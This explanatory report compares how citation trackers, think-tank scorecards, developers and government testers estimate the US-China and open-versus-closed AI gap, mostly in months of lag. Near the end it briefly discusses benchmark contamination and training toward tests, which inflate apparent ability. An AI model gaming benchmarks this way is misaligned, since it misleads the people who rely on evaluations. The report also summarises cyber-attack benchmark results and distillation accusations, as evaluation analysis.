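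Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators have accused ASPI of using the tracker to promote a "China threat" narrative. Such a motive would not change the citation counts, but ASPI chooses the technologies and the search terms, so a total such as 69 out of 74 depends partly on how it divided the list of technologies.

### How the choice of papers changes the leader

According to ASPI, China overtook the United States in highly cited machine learning papers in 2017. CSET used a more selective set of publications, papers from 13 top AI conferences, and found that the United States still led in 2019, with 51% of papers to China's 31%. China's share had grown from 13% in 2010, so both sources show it rising quickly. They disagree about who was ahead because the top 10% of a huge literature is a much broader group than the papers accepted at 13 conferences.

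Averaging over subfields can also change the date when one country catches up. Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019), in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China*, counted papers by keyword and calculated how many years China took to match each year's American total. For example, American institutions published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, and China first passed that number in 1993, a lag of six years.

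China caught up in total papers in about 2008, but its average lag across keywords did not reach zero until about 2011. Ish and colleagues attributed the difference to China's heavy focus on neural networks. A country can catch up in total output by publishing heavily in one subfield while it is still years behind in many others.

Their data left out papers in Chinese. A search for "machine learning" found 4,365 English-language papers from China, and a search for the Chinese term in a Chinese database found 10,733. They also did not use citations, so a trivial paper counted as much as an important one. Citations help account for quality but introduce another national bias. If researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country, a country with many researchers will have more highly cited papers, and dividing the credit among authors does not correct for this.

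### What published research leaves out

A country can lead in AI papers without leading in AI systems. Epoch AI found that the United States had developed every frontier model since 2023, although ASPI's data showed China well ahead in machine learning research. ASPI itself describes its results as a measure of research effort that points to a country's future ability.

Sometimes a country publishes heavily because it is behind. Wong Leung, Robin and Cave (2024), in *ASPI’s two-decade Critical Technology Tracker*, give the example of advanced aircraft engines, where China produced over 70% of high-impact research while trying to catch up with American manufacturers. Taiwan, by contrast, made 90% of the world's advanced chips but ranked only seventh in recent research on them. In drones, China led in both research and products. A country with a large share of papers may therefore be ahead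 or behind in the technology itself, and readers need other evidence to tell which.

It is hard to judge ASPI's claim that its tracker foreshadowed DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI model alarmed American investors in January 2025. The tracker did show years of Chinese growth in machine learning research. But it also showed China ahead in 57 of the 64 technologies it covered at the time, so a Chinese success in almost any of them would have seemed to confirm the tracker's findings.

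The link between papers and ability weakens further when leading developers stop publishing. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and training method from its 2023 technical report. Wong Leung and colleagues warn that sensitive research tends to move into classified or commercially confidential laboratories, and that in some fields this may have happened earlier in the United States than elsewhere. ASPI also counts only journal and conference papers, so it excludes any report that a company posts only on its website.

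When secrecy removes papers from the count, papers from other countries can take their place. Suppose that the top 10% of papers by citations consists of 100 papers, of which 40 are American, 40 Chinese and 20 from other countries. American companies then decide not to publish 20 of theirs. The citation threshold falls, and papers that had narrowly missed it fill the gap. If these new papers come from each country in the same proportions as the 80 that remain, the American share drops to 25% and the Chinese share rises to 50%. China now appears to lead two to one, although neither country's research has changed.

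Counting researchers instead of papers partly avoids this problem, because people remain visible for a while after they join a secretive company. ASPI's data put China first for papers, but when ASPI traced where the people who wrote the most-cited papers from 2020 to 2024 now work, it found that the United States employed the largest share. The researcher count covers all 74 technologies, not just AI, and includes only people whose careers ASPI could trace through a public register.

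Citation counts are also slow. The midpoint of ASPI's latest five-year window is the middle of 2023. According to ASPI's *Research*, a set of answers for the tracker's users, papers from 2026 will enter the data in June 2027. Frontier AI changes far more in three to five years than large fields of research usually do. In those fields the delay usually matters little, and the National Academies thought that repeating their own studies every three or five years would be enough.

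A virtual congress can be more up to date than citation counts, since experts may hear about new work from colleagues before it is published. Experts may also nominate someone from a secretive laboratory because of earlier papers. But they can't judge work they have never seen, and the longer a laboratory keeps its work secret, the more their nominations depend on its past reputation.

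## How experts and developers rate AI rivals today

Analysts who rate AI rivals can account for a new model within weeks, while citation counts take much longer to reflect it. Most analysts rely on public evidence, so they find secretive laboratories hard to judge. Developers know more, at least about their own models, but they also have more to gain from a favorable rating.

### "Contested" in 2022 and 2025

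The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American think tank that compares the United States and China in technology. It grew out of a conversation between Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. According to AI Today (2025), Kissinger suggested reviving an earlier study project with a new focus on AI and "the threat from China". Schmidt brought in the team he had led on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

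In its first "gaps analysis", SCSP (2023) assessed twelve technologies as they stood in 2022. It graded each as an American lead, a Chinese lead or contested, and used the same three grades for where the competition was heading. It also rated its confidence in each grade as low, moderate or high, and called this rating a "confidence interval", though it gave no numerical range.

AI was contested in both position and direction, with moderate confidence. SCSP had looked at several parts of what it called the AI stack, including these:

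| Part of the stack | SCSP's finding | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | United States ahead in designing advanced chips, but less securely than before | SCSP's own review of semiconductors |
| Data | China ahead in some types | 7.6 zettabytes generated in China in 2018, 6.9 in the United States |
| Algorithms | United States ahead | GPT-3 came first, but at least eight Chinese organisations had since released language and image models |
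| Applications | China increasingly competitive | Wide use of computer vision for surveillance |
| Talent | United States probably ahead | 1,431 American papers and 411 Chinese ones at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021 |

The United States led in three of these five parts and China in one at most, so "contested" was an overall judgement rather than a tally. A reader who cares most about algorithms and talent could argue from the same evidence that the United States leads. China's advantage in data is also smaller than it looks, because much of the growth came from surveillance video, which SCSP pointed out might be of little use outside computer vision.

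SCSP also described a Chinese self-assessment from 2022, a report that an institute at Peking University briefly put online. It placed China behind the United States in software, basic research funding, academic citations and top technical talent, but ahead in commercial drones and computer vision. The report's quick removal may mean that someone in authority found it too frank, though the reason could be more mundane.

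SCSP published the second gaps analysis, *Welcome to the Arena* (2025), in January 2025 for the incoming American administration. Its key findings state that the United States "maintains leadership" in AI while China narrows the gap. But the entry on AI, SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), again graded both position and direction as contested, with moderate confidence. Both can be true if the United States was slightly ahead and could easily lose its lead, but an official who read only the key findings would have reached a different conclusion from one who read only the entry.

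SCSP relied heavily on secondary sources for the entry, such as Stanford University's AI Index and newspaper articles. It noted that a handful of American companies had produced most of the world's foundation models (large general-purpose models) in five years, and that American private investment was almost nine times China's. It gave less evidence of what the models could do. It thought Chinese models were competing with "second-tier" American ones, and cited a news report that a DeepSeek model had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o.

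SCSP gave AI the same grades in 2022 and 2025, even though the models had changed enormously. Like the White House's "slight" lead, "contested" doesn't specify the size of a gap, so the grade could stay the same even if the lag changed a great deal. SCSP was more certain about batteries, where it had high confidence in a Chinese lead. Analysts can measure battery production capacity, and in 2023 China's was 1,705 gigawatt-hours, about 18 times the United States' 93.

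### How the Tech Scorecard reaches a grade

SCSP has since developed the Tech Scorecard, which divides a country's position in a technology into five dimensions:

- innovation leadership, which covers research and the performance of the best systems
- industrial capacity, including supply chains
- market ecosystem, meaning investment and commercial success
- talent pipeline
- national leverage, such as government strategy, regulation and alliances

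Only innovation leadership includes what a system can do. The other four concern the resources behind the technology or the ability to sell and deploy it. SCSP scores each dimension in six steps:

1. Analysts choose metrics that suit the technology.
2. They rate each metric's importance as high, medium or low. A metric gets less weight if it is less relevant, duplicates another or relies on weak data.
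3. They collect data from open sources, paid subscriptions and experts.
4. They score both countries on each metric from 1 (negligible or nascent) to 5 (state of the art or dominant).
5. They judge whether each metric has been moving towards the United States or China.
6. They combine the scores in each dimension according to importance. The country with the higher result leads that dimension.

If metric i has weight wᵢ and a country scores xᵢ on it, the country's score for the dimension is

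Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ

SCSP doesn't combine the scores for the five dimensions into a total, because that would require assumptions about how much each one matters. But the weights within a dimension can still determine who leads it, as in any composite index.

Some important metrics are badly measured, and China's output of advanced AI chips might be one of them. If analysts give such a metric less weight because its data is weak, the score depends more on whatever happens to be well documented. Keeping the weight and reporting a wider margin of error would show readers how uncertain the result is.

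The trend is also hard to interpret. Analysts may compare research with the previous year but government strategy with five or ten years earlier, then count how many metrics favour each country. This count shows which country has gained on more of the important metrics, but not how fast.

SCSP's analysts make these decisions with help from experts in industry and universities. SCSP acknowledges that expert judgement makes the scores subjective, and tries to limit bias by consulting several people and giving them written scoring rules. Experts can name an overall leader without a formula. For example, SCSP (2026) gave the United States a "slight overall lead" in quantum technology. That judgement still depends on how much weight each dimension received, which readers can't see.

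SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) listed five scorecards in late November: robotics, autonomous vehicles, quantum technology, biotechnology and small nuclear reactors. None covered AI as a whole. In autonomous vehicles, SCSP considered American technology superior but thought China's industrial capacity and national deployment strategy cancelled out the advantage. The innovation score, rather than the overall verdict, is therefore the relevant measure of whose cars drive better.

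The scorecard has the advantage of rating both countries on the same metrics. SCSP notes that American intelligence agencies assess China but have no mandate to compare it with the United States. JTEC's panels had a similar weakness, since they toured only Japanese laboratories.

SCSP also has a stake in the result. It wants the White House to set up a council on technology competition, and presents the scorecard as a sample of the work the council would do. The case for a council is strongest if the race is close, because a secure American lead would make a council seem unnecessary. That is a good reason to check the evidence behind a grade of "contested", though the grade may still be right.

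### Two estimates in months

In May 2025, *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* estimated that Chinese generative models were three to six months behind their American rivals and that the lag was shrinking. Insikt Group, the research division of the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, made the estimate.

The basis for the estimate is not entirely clear. Insikt Group attributes it in one place to publicly available Elo scores, and in another to Elo scores, other benchmarks and "industry expert assessments". The experts may have changed the estimate substantially or just agreed with it. If they had already seen the public scores, their agreement added little new evidence.

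Elo scores come from chess. In AI, they usually summarise how often people prefer one model's answer to another's. If model A is d points ahead of model B, people should prefer A's answer with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. These ratings measure which answers people like, and people may not notice a difference in ability that appears only on very hard tasks.

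Insikt Group also compared the two countries in funding, regulation, talent, adoption and computing power. It found that China either trailed or had no clear lead in each area, and considered China unlikely to overtake the United States in a lasting way by 2030. But it expected Chinese models to be better at times or in some sectors. Among other things, it advised Western AI companies to better protect their intellectual property from theft, a threat that creates business for security firms.

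Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 16 April 2026 that the best Chinese models lagged American ones by "several months or more" (Chan, 2026). This sets a rough minimum but no maximum, so it is consistent with a lag of five months or of two years.

For general ability, Chan relied on industry benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. He also argued that China was running several different races, and his testimony amounts to a set of separate ratings:

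| Area | Chan's assessment | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| General model ability | United States ahead by several months or more | Industry benchmarks |
| Autonomous driving | Waymo and Tesla lead | General reputation |
| AI models for robots | Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind among the best | His own judgement |
| Mass production of robots | China better placed | Supply chains, and more than 5,000 humanoid robots from one Chinese company in 2025 |
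| Use of open-weight models | China ahead | Downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models |
| Individual AI chips | Nvidia well ahead of Chinese chipmakers | Processing speed and memory |

The evidence is much stronger in some rows than in others. Anyone can check download counts, though one company may download a model many times and never use it. The rating for autonomous driving is based on Waymo and Tesla being "widely regarded" as leaders, the kind of common opinion Seki distrusted in expert surveys.

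On the day Chan described a clear American lead, Rogelberg (2026), in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reported that Stanford's AI Index had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. The Next Web (2026), in its article on the Stanford report, reported that the best American model scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard in March and the best Chinese model 1,464. By the Elo formula, that gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The American lead could still be much larger on the long tasks that Chan included.

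The Next Web also described the American lead as less than three percentage points, apparently because the 39-point lead is 2.7% of 1,464. That percentage means little, because Elo scores have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every score would leave the expected win rates unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6%.

### What Chinese developers say about their own position

On 10 January 2026, several of China's leading AI developers discussed the gap in public at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing. Tsinghua University hosted it with Zhipu, an AI company also known as Z.ai. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes an abridged English translation.

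Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said that the gap between China and the United States "might still be widening", even though recent Chinese releases might make people think China had overtaken the United States. In ChinaTalk's translation, he explained that most American models are closed-source. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) instead quoted him as saying that the United States had many unreleased models.

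Tang's argument is much stronger in eWeek's translation. Outsiders can't download a closed-source model, but they can usually pay to use it and compare it with Chinese models, whereas they can't test an unreleased model. However, Tang himself would have had little direct knowledge of models that American companies had not released.

Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, was the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* reported that he put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at "below 20 percent" and called even 20% very optimistic. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also attributed the figure to Lin, but eWeek presented his forecast as the shared view of researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups.

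There was no such consensus. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was very optimistic that the world's leading AI company could be Chinese within the same period, according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. He pointed to electric vehicles, where Chinese companies caught up quickly once others had proved the technology. His optimism depended on progress in chipmaking, more demand from business customers and a greater willingness to take risks.

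Lin's forecast is also weak evidence of the present lag, because even a developer only a few months behind will not catch up unless it improves faster than the leader. Lin was cautious mainly because of computing power. He thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much as China, and said Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount into the next generation of research.

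The developers were most informative about particular abilities. Tang said that Zhipu's GLM-4.5 did well in tests of coding, reasoning and independent action when it came out in July 2025, and that it was briefly the best Chinese model. Then users asked it to write a playable version of the video game *Plants vs. Zombies*, and the result was full of bugs, a weakness the test scores had not revealed. Zhipu responded by training its model in many realistic programming environments.

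Yao was confident that Chinese teams could reproduce a method within months once somebody had shown that it worked. His example was pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He saw less willingness to work on unsolved problems such as long-term memory or learning continuously after release. If he is right, the Chinese lag should be short in established subfields and longer in ones that depend on a new idea.

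### How interests can change an answer

Zhipu had recently gone public, so its chief scientist, Tang, had a reason to tell investors that China was catching up. Tang's warning that the gap might be widening went against that interest, which makes it more credible. But pessimism can also benefit a developer, because stressing a shortage of computing power helps it argue for more money and chips.

The same aim can favour either answer:

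| Speaker | Reason to call the gap small | Reason to call the gap large |
|---|---|---|
| Follower raising money | Investors want a company that can win | A large gap shows how much funding it needs |
| Leader raising money | A close rival makes new spending urgent | A secure lead supports a high valuation |
| Supporter of export controls | A narrow lead needs protection | A wide lead shows that the controls work |
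| Opponent of export controls | The rival caught up despite the controls | A distant rival is not a threat |

Knowing who made an estimate is not enough to correct it. Chan, for example, argued that American export controls had slowed Chinese AI in the short term but had pushed China to build its own chip industry. He supported keeping the controls while giving more attention to other policies. That position is consistent with a Chinese lag of several months or a much shorter one.

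Fear of a rival can also increase funding for the whole industry. Recorded Future thought that Chinese advances, "whether real or speculative", were very likely increasing American funding for AI research. It compared the situation to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had poor information about Soviet missiles until satellite images corrected it.

Modesty is harder to account for than money. A Chinese scientist on a stage with senior colleagues may play down his own work out of courtesy, or to avoid making a promise he can't keep. Suppose we start out thinking the gap is as likely to be widening as not. If Tang would give his warning 60% of the time when the gap was widening and 20% of the time when it wasn't, hearing it raises the probability of a widening gap from 50% to 75%. If modesty raised that 20% to 50%, hearing the warning would raise the probability only to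 about 55%.

Chan told the committee that Anthropic had accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns. These companies can examine their own customer accounts, so they have evidence that outsiders lack. But the accusation implies that their rivals owe some of their progress to American models, and it strengthens the case for restrictions on China.

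Chan took the accusations seriously but did not think distillation fully explained China's progress. He argued that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that Chinese laboratories had published real innovations that American researchers recognised. His answer was fairly independent, given that the committee had called its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

### Grading developers on safety

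Outside experts also grade individual AI companies, though not always on ability. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on how responsibly they manage the risks of their technology. The nine are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, publishes the index twice a year.

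A panel of technical and governance experts grades each company in six domains, which in the December 2025 edition were risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. No company scored above a D in that domain (Fortune, 2025).

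No company scored above a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which used evidence from before 4 June. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reported scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, and an F each for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If the index uses the common American scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B− 2.7, Anthropic just missed a B−.

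These grades can't show which company's models are most capable. xAI failed on safety, yet it had one of the ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' study. The grades may look like a capability ranking because the three highest-scoring companies also took turns setting records on Epoch AI's capability index between September 2024 and June 2026. The grades also don't certify that a model is safe to use, as eWeek pointed out, since they depend partly on governance and transparency.

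The reviewers for the December edition used public documents, plus survey answers from five of the eight companies covered. A company that answers the survey can therefore get credit for work that a company that doesn't answer also does. Suppose two companies follow the same ten safety practices and have each published evidence of four. If only one describes the other six in the survey, a panel that counts only what it can confirm will credit that company with ten practices and the other with four.

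The institute says it wants to use "reputational pressure" to raise standards. Rewarding openness serves that aim, but so does giving low grades, because a company with an A would have little reason to change. The institute reduces this conflict of interest by having an outside panel do the grading, although it still runs the index.

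## Testing the rivals' AI systems directly

Anyone who can run two rival models can give both the same tasks and count how many each solves, so the comparison doesn't depend on what developers disclose or what experts have heard. Government institutes in the United States and Britain now test foreign and open-weight models this way, as do independent researchers. Most of their estimates for 2026 put the followers three to ten months behind the leaders.

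### From scores to months

A tester can convert a score into a time lag only with scores for the leader's older models on the same tasks. Those scores show when the leader first reached the follower's level.

*How far behind are open models* measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks. It sets thresholds on a benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measures the time from when a closed model (one that outsiders can use only through its developer) first crosses a threshold to when an open-weight model does. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on its release on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of them on 20 January 2025, so each of those crossings counts as a lag of 4.3 months in January 2025.

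Thresholds that only closed models have crossed don't count, because nobody knows how long open models will need to reach them.

Missing scores can also distort the lag. If nobody tested the first closed model to reach a threshold, the lag is measured from a later model and looks too short. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether the models in each pair were plausibly the first to reach the threshold, and the human researchers overruled it where they thought it was too strict. Some data points therefore depend on a guess about how an untested model would have scored.

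The other approach combines many benchmarks into one capability score before looking up the date. Epoch AI does this with the ECI, and the American government uses a similar method.

### Eight months behind, according to CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the month of its release. CAISI (2026) found it the most capable Chinese model it had tested, but about eight months behind the American frontier. The model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out 8.5 months earlier.

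| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
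| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | No score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

GPT-5.5, which came out within a day of DeepSeek V4, scored 39 points higher than it in cyber, 33 higher in abstract reasoning, and 34 higher on PortBench, which tests rewriting a program in another programming language. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 was within 3 points of GPT-5.5 and ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on all three tests. CAISI estimated the cyber score from only part of the benchmark, so the 39-point gap is less certain than the others.

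To combine these results, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which students of different abilities answer questions of varying difficulty. Model i has a capability θᵢ and task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ECI. Epoch AI fits the scores of whole benchmarks and lets each benchmark have its own slope. CAISI fits individual tasks and gives them all the same slope. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with equal weight for each of the five domains and for each benchmark within a domain.

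CAISI then put the capabilities on a scale where 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 means it had 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time.

The 95% interval around DeepSeek V4's score was plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by 460 points in the 8.5 months from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points equals about two weeks of progress.

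That interval leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of benchmarks. In CAISI's statistical model, the information a task gives about an AI model's capability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the AI model solves the task. This is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and 0.03 for one it solves 97% of the time. The mathematics tests were so easy that they hardly separated the leading models, so most of the measured gap had to come from the harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test in CAISI's published results. If none of the older benchmarks in the fit tested abstract reasoning, ARC-AGI-2 alone had a fifth of the weight.

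CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek V4 did well. It ran the model on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. Its mandate is less neutral, since it evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan and has the task of advancing "American leadership in AI". Other testers therefore have reason to check its choice of benchmarks, and several independent measures show a smaller lag.

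### DeepSeek's own estimate

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), puts the model "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier, but only in reasoning. On standard reasoning benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, and slightly lower than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 was then 4.4 months old and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.1 months old, so the results, read strictly, imply a lag of between 2.1 and 4.4 months. DeepSeek reported a slightly longer lag than its own benchmarks implied, which is unusual for a company presenting a new product.

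Its results for agents (models that work through many steps using tools) suggest a longer lag. In an internal evaluation, DeepSeek V4 outperformed Claude Sonnet 4.5, then 6.8 months old, and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, then 5 months old.

Commentators tended to apply the 3-to-6-month figure to the whole model. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* called it broadly consistent with estimates of a seven-month American lead. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also quoted it without limiting it to reasoning, and added that the real distance "feels further".

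CAISI compared its results with DeepSeek's. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. It fell behind on tests that DeepSeek did not report, including ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek's estimate of a 3 to 6 month lag on reasoning benchmarks and CAISI's estimate of eight months on a broader set can therefore both be fair.

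### Epoch AI's four months

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months. Epoch grouped models by whether their weights were open, not by country, so this figure is not directly comparable to CAISI's eight months, although people often compare the two. Epoch also had no ECI score for DeepSeek V4 at the time, so its estimate can neither support nor contradict CAISI's for that model.

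For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the lags between the two dates. The average rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score.

Converting Epoch's performance gap into months brings its result even closer to CAISI's. The best closed model was on average 8 points ahead on the ECI, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, that is a lead of 6.9 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 9.4 months that includes CAISI's estimate. Epoch's four-month headline figure is lower mainly because its test resolves uncertainty in the open model's favor.

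The timing of the measurement has the opposite effect. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day each day until its next release. CAISI in effect measured the lag at DeepSeek V4's release, while Epoch averaged over every day. If a new open-weight leader came out every two months, the average would be about a month longer than the lag on release day.

### Cyber operations

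The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published estimates for one subfield, cyber. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 (an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai) were 4 to 7 months behind closed models. In 2025, it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

The shorter lag comes from 70 narrow tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering, only eight of them at expert level. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older. AISI matched DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older, but Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed DeepSeek V4 between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would allow a lag of up to 8.5 months. A success rate from 70 tasks can have a standard error of 6 percentage points, so it is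 often hard to tell which of two earlier models is the better match.

AISI also ran the models in a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was 6.7 months older. DeepSeek V4 didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was 6.8 months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. So DeepSeek V4's lag on this test was probably longer than the top of AISI's range and close to CAISI's eight months. AISI gives less weight to these simulations because it has only a few. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the cyber skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan.

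AISI warns against using its results to judge other abilities. CAISI's table supports the warning, since a DeepSeek model that was far behind in cyber was almost level in mathematics.

The lag in cyber may have grown since. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had made two of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI declined to predict whether open models would match them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind in cyber. Epoch used different tests, so the two estimates don't establish that the lag grew.

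Moonshot's Kimi K3 was one of the first Chinese models to come out after those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
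| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The first two rows are from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The 76% figure is from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. One success is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%, and six successes with 26% to 88%. The average number of steps is better evidence because it also counts the steps completed in failed attempts. The two institutes did not give a lag in months. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 was based only on ExploitBench, so it had a wider margin of error than the other models' scores.

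The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the uneven results. This would fit Chan's argument that copying a stronger model's outputs improves a model only to a limited extent, but a cyber test can't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

### Why one model can have several lags

Several testers compared GLM-5.2 with older closed models, so its results show how much the lag depends on the test. The last column shows how old the matching model was when GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026.

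| Test | GLM-5.2 performed like | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Under 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's cyber score | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

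The Artificial Analysis figure is from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). CAISI's two scores and Z.ai's claim appear in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

Only Z.ai's claim conflicts with another row. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.7 in coding, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 solved 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had solved 60%. The other rows measure different things, so their results can differ without conflicting. A model can be four months behind at finding a flaw in a program and nearly seven months behind at carrying out a whole attack.

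Going by CAISI's reports alone, the Chinese lag fell from about eight months with DeepSeek V4 to about six with GLM-5.2, less than two months later. But the second report left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4's weakest domains, and added ExploitBench. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the change in tests.

People comparing answers on the Arena website preferred Kimi K3's front-end code (code for the part of a website that users see) to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported this result under a headline about AI in general, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the same model was about five months behind on the ECI and far behind the leaders in cyber.

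Stanford's 2.7% American lead of March 2026 also comes from Arena, and it is a gap in performance, not a lag in months. The 39 Arena points behind that percentage aren't directly comparable with the 460 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 in CAISI's evaluation. On both scales 400 points mean tenfold odds, but Arena's odds are about which of two answers a person prefers, while CAISI's are about solving a task. If two models both answer everyday questions well, people may hardly prefer one to the other, even if only one of them can solve the hardest tasks.

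The sources also disagree about the trend. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cited outside data showing that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. *How far behind are open models* found that the lag was shortest around January 2025 and had grown since. Both can be right if the lag shrank quickly before R1 and grew more slowly afterwards. A claim that China or open models are "catching up" therefore needs a starting date.

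### Leaked and faulty tests

Benchmark questions on the public internet can end up in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer it could not have worked out. Developers can also train on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark without using its questions.

Open-weight models do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private. *How far behind are open models* puts them 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. If leaked questions and narrow training explain most of this difference, CAISI's estimate of eight months is a better guide to performance on new tasks than Epoch's estimate of four. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason.

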